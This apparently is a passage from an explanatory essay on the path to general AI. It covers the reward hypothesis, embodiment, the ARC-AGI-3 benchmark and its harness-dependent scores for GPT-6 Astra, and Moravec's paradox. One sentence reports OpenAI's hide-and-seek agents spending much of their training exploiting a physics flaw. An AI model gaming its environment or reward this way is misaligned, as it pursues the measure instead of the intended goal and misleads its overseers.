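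The results since 2018 only partly resemble this. The cube hand, the hide-and-seek agents and π0.7 came from different teams that each used their own tests, so they do not form a series. Generalist reduced the robot data needed per task within one line of models, but the tasks also became shorter and the success rate fell. The two versions of SIMA are easier to compare because both faced the same unfamiliar *Minecraft* tasks, and the second had some success on far more kinds of them. Its abilities were broader, but two versions cannot establish a trend, and the game does not test physical manipulation.

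### Reward as a sufficient cause

Some researchers have a theory of why game-playing agents might be on the path to general intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. A sufficiently powerful agent would then acquire perception, language, social intelligence and generalization in pursuit of reward, without a separate training objective for each. Wang's review slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, give the conclusion that powerful reinforcement learning agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence".

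Lecture slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment and mention a kitchen robot that tries to maximize cleanliness. To do this well, the robot would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where they belong and handle them without breaking any. It would also do better if it understood a remark that guests were coming. Maximizing a simple reward in a complicated environment can therefore require many abilities. OpenAI's agents similarly learned to build forts from a reward based only on whether they were seen.

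Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless. He says Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and only repeat that known solutions are consistent with it. The hypothesis is hard to refute because, if an agent maximizes its reward without becoming intelligent, a supporter can always reply that its world was not rich enough. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response, disputes the narrower assumption that one number can represent everything an agent should care about. It proposes a vector reward, which keeps objectives such as cleanliness and safety separate.

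The word "enough" also doesn't specify how long the process would take. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) gives a precedent for the claim that the process can work at all, since Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm and produced human intelligence. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn how to produce general AI. One part searches for better network designs, a second searches for better learning algorithms, and a third generates suitable environments to learn in. He contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers build general AI themselves, and argues that either could succeed first.

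DeepMind's XLand is a partial example of the third part, and AdA, which learned to learn new games, adds something of the second. But in both, people chose the objects, the physics and the kinds of rule, as OpenAI had done for hide-and-seek. This is the most obvious objection to treating such experiments as small versions of evolution. Evolution had no designer to make intelligence useful, but it took place across a whole planet over a very long time. It also produced only one species with advanced technology, so even a rich world full of competitors does not reliably produce such a species.

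Programs have begun to design the worlds, and a supporter can argue that they will take over this task. Language models already propose tasks, and generators such as Genie 3 produce whole scenes. But these models learned from text and video that people made, so the worlds they design still depend on human knowledge. The method may still work very well, but this dependence weakens the claim that reward produced the agents' abilities.

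Simulated worlds also have limits that the physical world does not. OpenAI's agents ran out of strategies after six phases and spent much of their training on a flaw in the physics. An agent could escape these limits by learning in the physical world, but training would take far longer. If a physical round of hide-and-seek lasted one minute, the 25 million games before the first fort would take about 48 years, and the 458 million games before the last phase would take about 870. A thousand physical arenas would reduce the 870 years to less than one. A rich company might manage that, but the resulting robots would be good at a single game.

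The objection with the most direct evidence is that those skills fail to carry over. Hide-and-seek pretraining gave at best a slight advantage on new building tasks. The best counterevidence comes from XLand, where practice on a huge variety of games considerably raised scores on unfamiliar ones. This supports a modified hypothesis, that reward produces reusable skills if the tasks vary enough. Judging by AdA, competition seems less important.

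Silver and Sutton (2025) have since restated the case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, with more attention to where the data come from. They predict that new agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the same point in a lecture, using a video of an infant crawling and examining toys. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that people generate new knowledge through such experience and that language models still can't. The Decoder connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that methods that use little built-in human knowledge and a lot of computing power tend to perform best in the long run.

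Silver and Sutton grant that language models have achieved a "sweeping level of generality" from human data, so the broadest systems so far did not begin by learning from reward. Reinforcement learning made language models better at reasoning, and it improved SIMA 2 and the robots that make espresso, but in each case it started from a model that had already learned a great deal from people. Experience may still take such agents beyond human ability. The evidence that it could also have given them their breadth comes mainly from evolution, which no laboratory can repeat.

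### Whether intelligence needs a body

If general intelligence develops through physical interaction, a robot hand is a more promising place to look for it than a chatbot. Mitchell lists the opposite assumption, that intelligence is all in the brain, as her fourth fallacy. That assumption has a long history in philosophy, and she cites an influential version from the early AI researchers Newell and Simon, who held that manipulating symbols is enough for general intelligent action. In their view, a body supplies input and carries out commands but contributes little to thought.

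The theory of embodied cognition holds instead that thought depends on the body. Mitchell cites evidence that the brain structures used for thinking are closely linked to those used for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical ones. Everyday metaphors such as "grasping" an argument are one sign of this. She concludes that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system and that it is unclear whether its parts can be separated.

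This is good evidence about people, whose brains evolved to control bodies. Other intelligent systems may not all need the same history, just as aircraft do not need to flap their wings to fly as birds do.

Brooks argued that intelligence should be built up from a body's direct interaction with its surroundings, and he built robots to support this view. His early robots at MIT, some shaped like insects, reacted to their surroundings with hardly any internal description of the world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks an agent needs a world model, a learned ability to predict what will happen next and how its own actions would change that. Such a model could in principle be learned from video, without a body. This is nearly the reverse of Brooks's early approach, though the two are often grouped together because LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence.

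The claim that language models are missing the physical world can mean that they have never acted, or that they cannot predict the consequences of acting. The second claim is easier to test, because an evaluator can put a model in an unfamiliar world and see whether it works out the rules.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation's 2026 paper introduces, is a test of this kind. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and 110 of them are private. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games contain no words or familiar symbols. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check resembles Chollet's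 definition of generalization difficulty, which also compares program lengths.

*ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve all the games. More exactly, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt.

The score measures how efficiently a player learns, with actions as the unit of experience:

level score = (actions of a good human player / actions of the AI)²

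An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person receives 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. This is about what a player would get across the 55 private games for efficiently completing only the first level of four of them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra, one of the frontier agents that later operated robot arms in RoboColosseum, reached 62.7%. A player could earn that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, so the score is not the percentage of games Astra solved.

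These figures come from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and lets it carry notes from turn to turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when it could keep its reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

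OpenAI seems to be right that memory was a large part of the problem. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the second harness however much reasoning the testers allowed it, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. The standard harness's score is still the right one for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

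With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen. But Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

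This result is hard to reconcile with the view that an AI needs a body to understand how an unfamiliar world works. Astra built a model of each game and planned with it by writing itself compact notes on where objects were, what moved them and which steps to take next. The notes were in a kind of improvised algebra, which is closer to Newell and Simon's idea of intelligence than to Brooks's.

Defenders of embodiment can reply that the games are turn-based and deterministic, with a few keys replacing all motor control, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. LeCun's world model has to predict cloth, liquids and people, whose behavior is too complex to write as a line of algebra. Astra also did not learn from text alone. Its developers trained it to use computers, which involves acting and seeing what happens, so its success counts mainly against the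 idea that intelligence requires physical interaction and is compatible with the idea that it requires interaction of some kind.

Training data are another reason for caution. The foundation believes that recent models had seen a lot of material from its earlier puzzles. A Google model, for example, correctly named the colours that the puzzles assign to numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, so direct recall is unlikely. But a developer can generate many similar games and train on them, and outsiders do not know whether OpenAI did. Preparing for particular games can also produce misleading scores. In the foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another when it used software that researchers had written after studying a few of the games.

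ARC Prize calls Astra's performance meaningful progress toward generalization but is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It set the standards for both judgments before the result. At the launch, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also said before the jump that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months meets that standard.

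It also comes closer than any robotics result to the kind of series that answers the first-step fallacy. The test stayed the same, and an outside body chose tasks that were new to the models. But the test measured the ability to learn the rules of small games, and robots need much more than that.

### Moravec's paradox and the meaning of "general"

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving perception and movement for around a billion years, so these abilities are highly developed and largely unconscious, while deliberate reasoning is more recent and less developed. People therefore misjudge which tasks are hard. In 2016 the deep learning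 pioneer Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Inserting a light bulb takes a person hardly any thought, but Google DeepMind's humanoid succeeded 36% of the time.

Astra is an unusually clear example because the same model was tested on both games and robot tasks. It learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. In RoboColosseum's open trials, Astra was among the best systems, but no system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. The tests differ in many ways, and the robot interface may have limited Astra's performance, but we would expect a child who had mastered the games to be able to put a cup on a shelf.

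A rival explanation for the paradox is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but recorded very little movement. If this data gap is the main problem, dexterity should improve steadily as companies collect recordings. But if evolution gave animals something that recordings do not capture, such as the fine use of touch that Brooks stresses, progress should stall on the tasks that depend on it.

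Whether weak dexterity counts against generality, or only against usefulness in the physical world, depends on what "general" means.

| Definition of generality | Does weak dexterity count against it? |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of non-physical tasks | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest grade: all human cognitive tasks | No, unless controlling a hand counts as cognitive |
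| OpenAI: a standard based on economic work | Yes, as far as the work is physical |
| ARC Prize: able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | Yes |
| General-purpose agent: many unrelated tasks and settings | Only if it leaves out most physical settings |

ARC Prize's definition covers knitting and plumbing, but its benchmark leaves out motor control, so even a perfect score could not show that a system meets the definition. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two scores, similarly points out that puzzle scores cannot show whether a system meets OpenAI's standard.

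These differences explain much of the public argument about Astra. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", while Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School describes "jagged AGI", which is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. Someone who counts only computer work will see fewer and smaller gaps in ability than someone who also counts physical work, such as work in a kitchen.

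A paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to pick up a cup, which is a common argument for leaving the body out when judging intelligence. The argument applies to robots only when the hardware is at fault. If a person can do a job by steering the robot remotely, through the same cameras and with the same gripper, the arm is good enough and the policy is at fault. Physical Intelligence's operators showed that an arm was good enough for folding shirts by doing it themselves, though the arm was new to them. An agent that fails where a novice operator succeeds lacks a skill that people acquire quickly, and that should count against it on Chollet's view of intelligence.

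Physical ability need not count for much in a definition of generality. An agent that could do any office job but no manual one would be far more general than any machine before 2020, and calling it "not general" would hide that. But it is a mistake to change the definition partway through an argument, for example by using a model's success at games as evidence that household robots are close.

### Results that would separate the camps

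Many of these disagreements are partly about words, but some lead to different predictions. People who see the robotics results as steps toward generality expect the preparation for each new job to keep shrinking, even as the jobs get longer. Someone who shares Dreyfus's view expects it to shrink for jobs that resemble earlier ones and to jump back up when a job needs common sense, such as tidying a room where some of the papers on the floor matter. A company could publish the hours of data, engineering and human help behind each new job, in the order it took them on, which would provide a direct measurement of r.

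Researchers could test the claim that reward in a rich enough world is sufficient for generality by training an agent only by trial and error in computer-generated worlds, with no human text, video or recordings. They could then compare it with an agent like SIMA 2 in a commercial game such as *ASKA*. If the claim is right, the gap between the two agents should close as the training worlds become more varied. If breadth comes mainly from human knowledge, the first agent should keep doing well in its training worlds but poorly in games made by others. Training it would be expensive, and a failure would not persuade everyone, since supporters of the claim could still ask for richer worlds.

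The useful comparison for the embodiment debate is between future frontier agents' scores on unfamiliar games and their success with robots. Suppose outsiders test a new model with no robot training on tasks that a person can do by operating the same robot arm. Those who think a body is unnecessary expect the model's success rate to rise well above 13% as its reasoning and interface improve. Those who think physical experience is essential expect it to plan sensibly and reach for the right object, but to keep dropping it until the model is trained on recordings from robots. Developers would have to disclose whether their models had trained on such recordings, because otherwise both camps could cite a success as evidence for their view.
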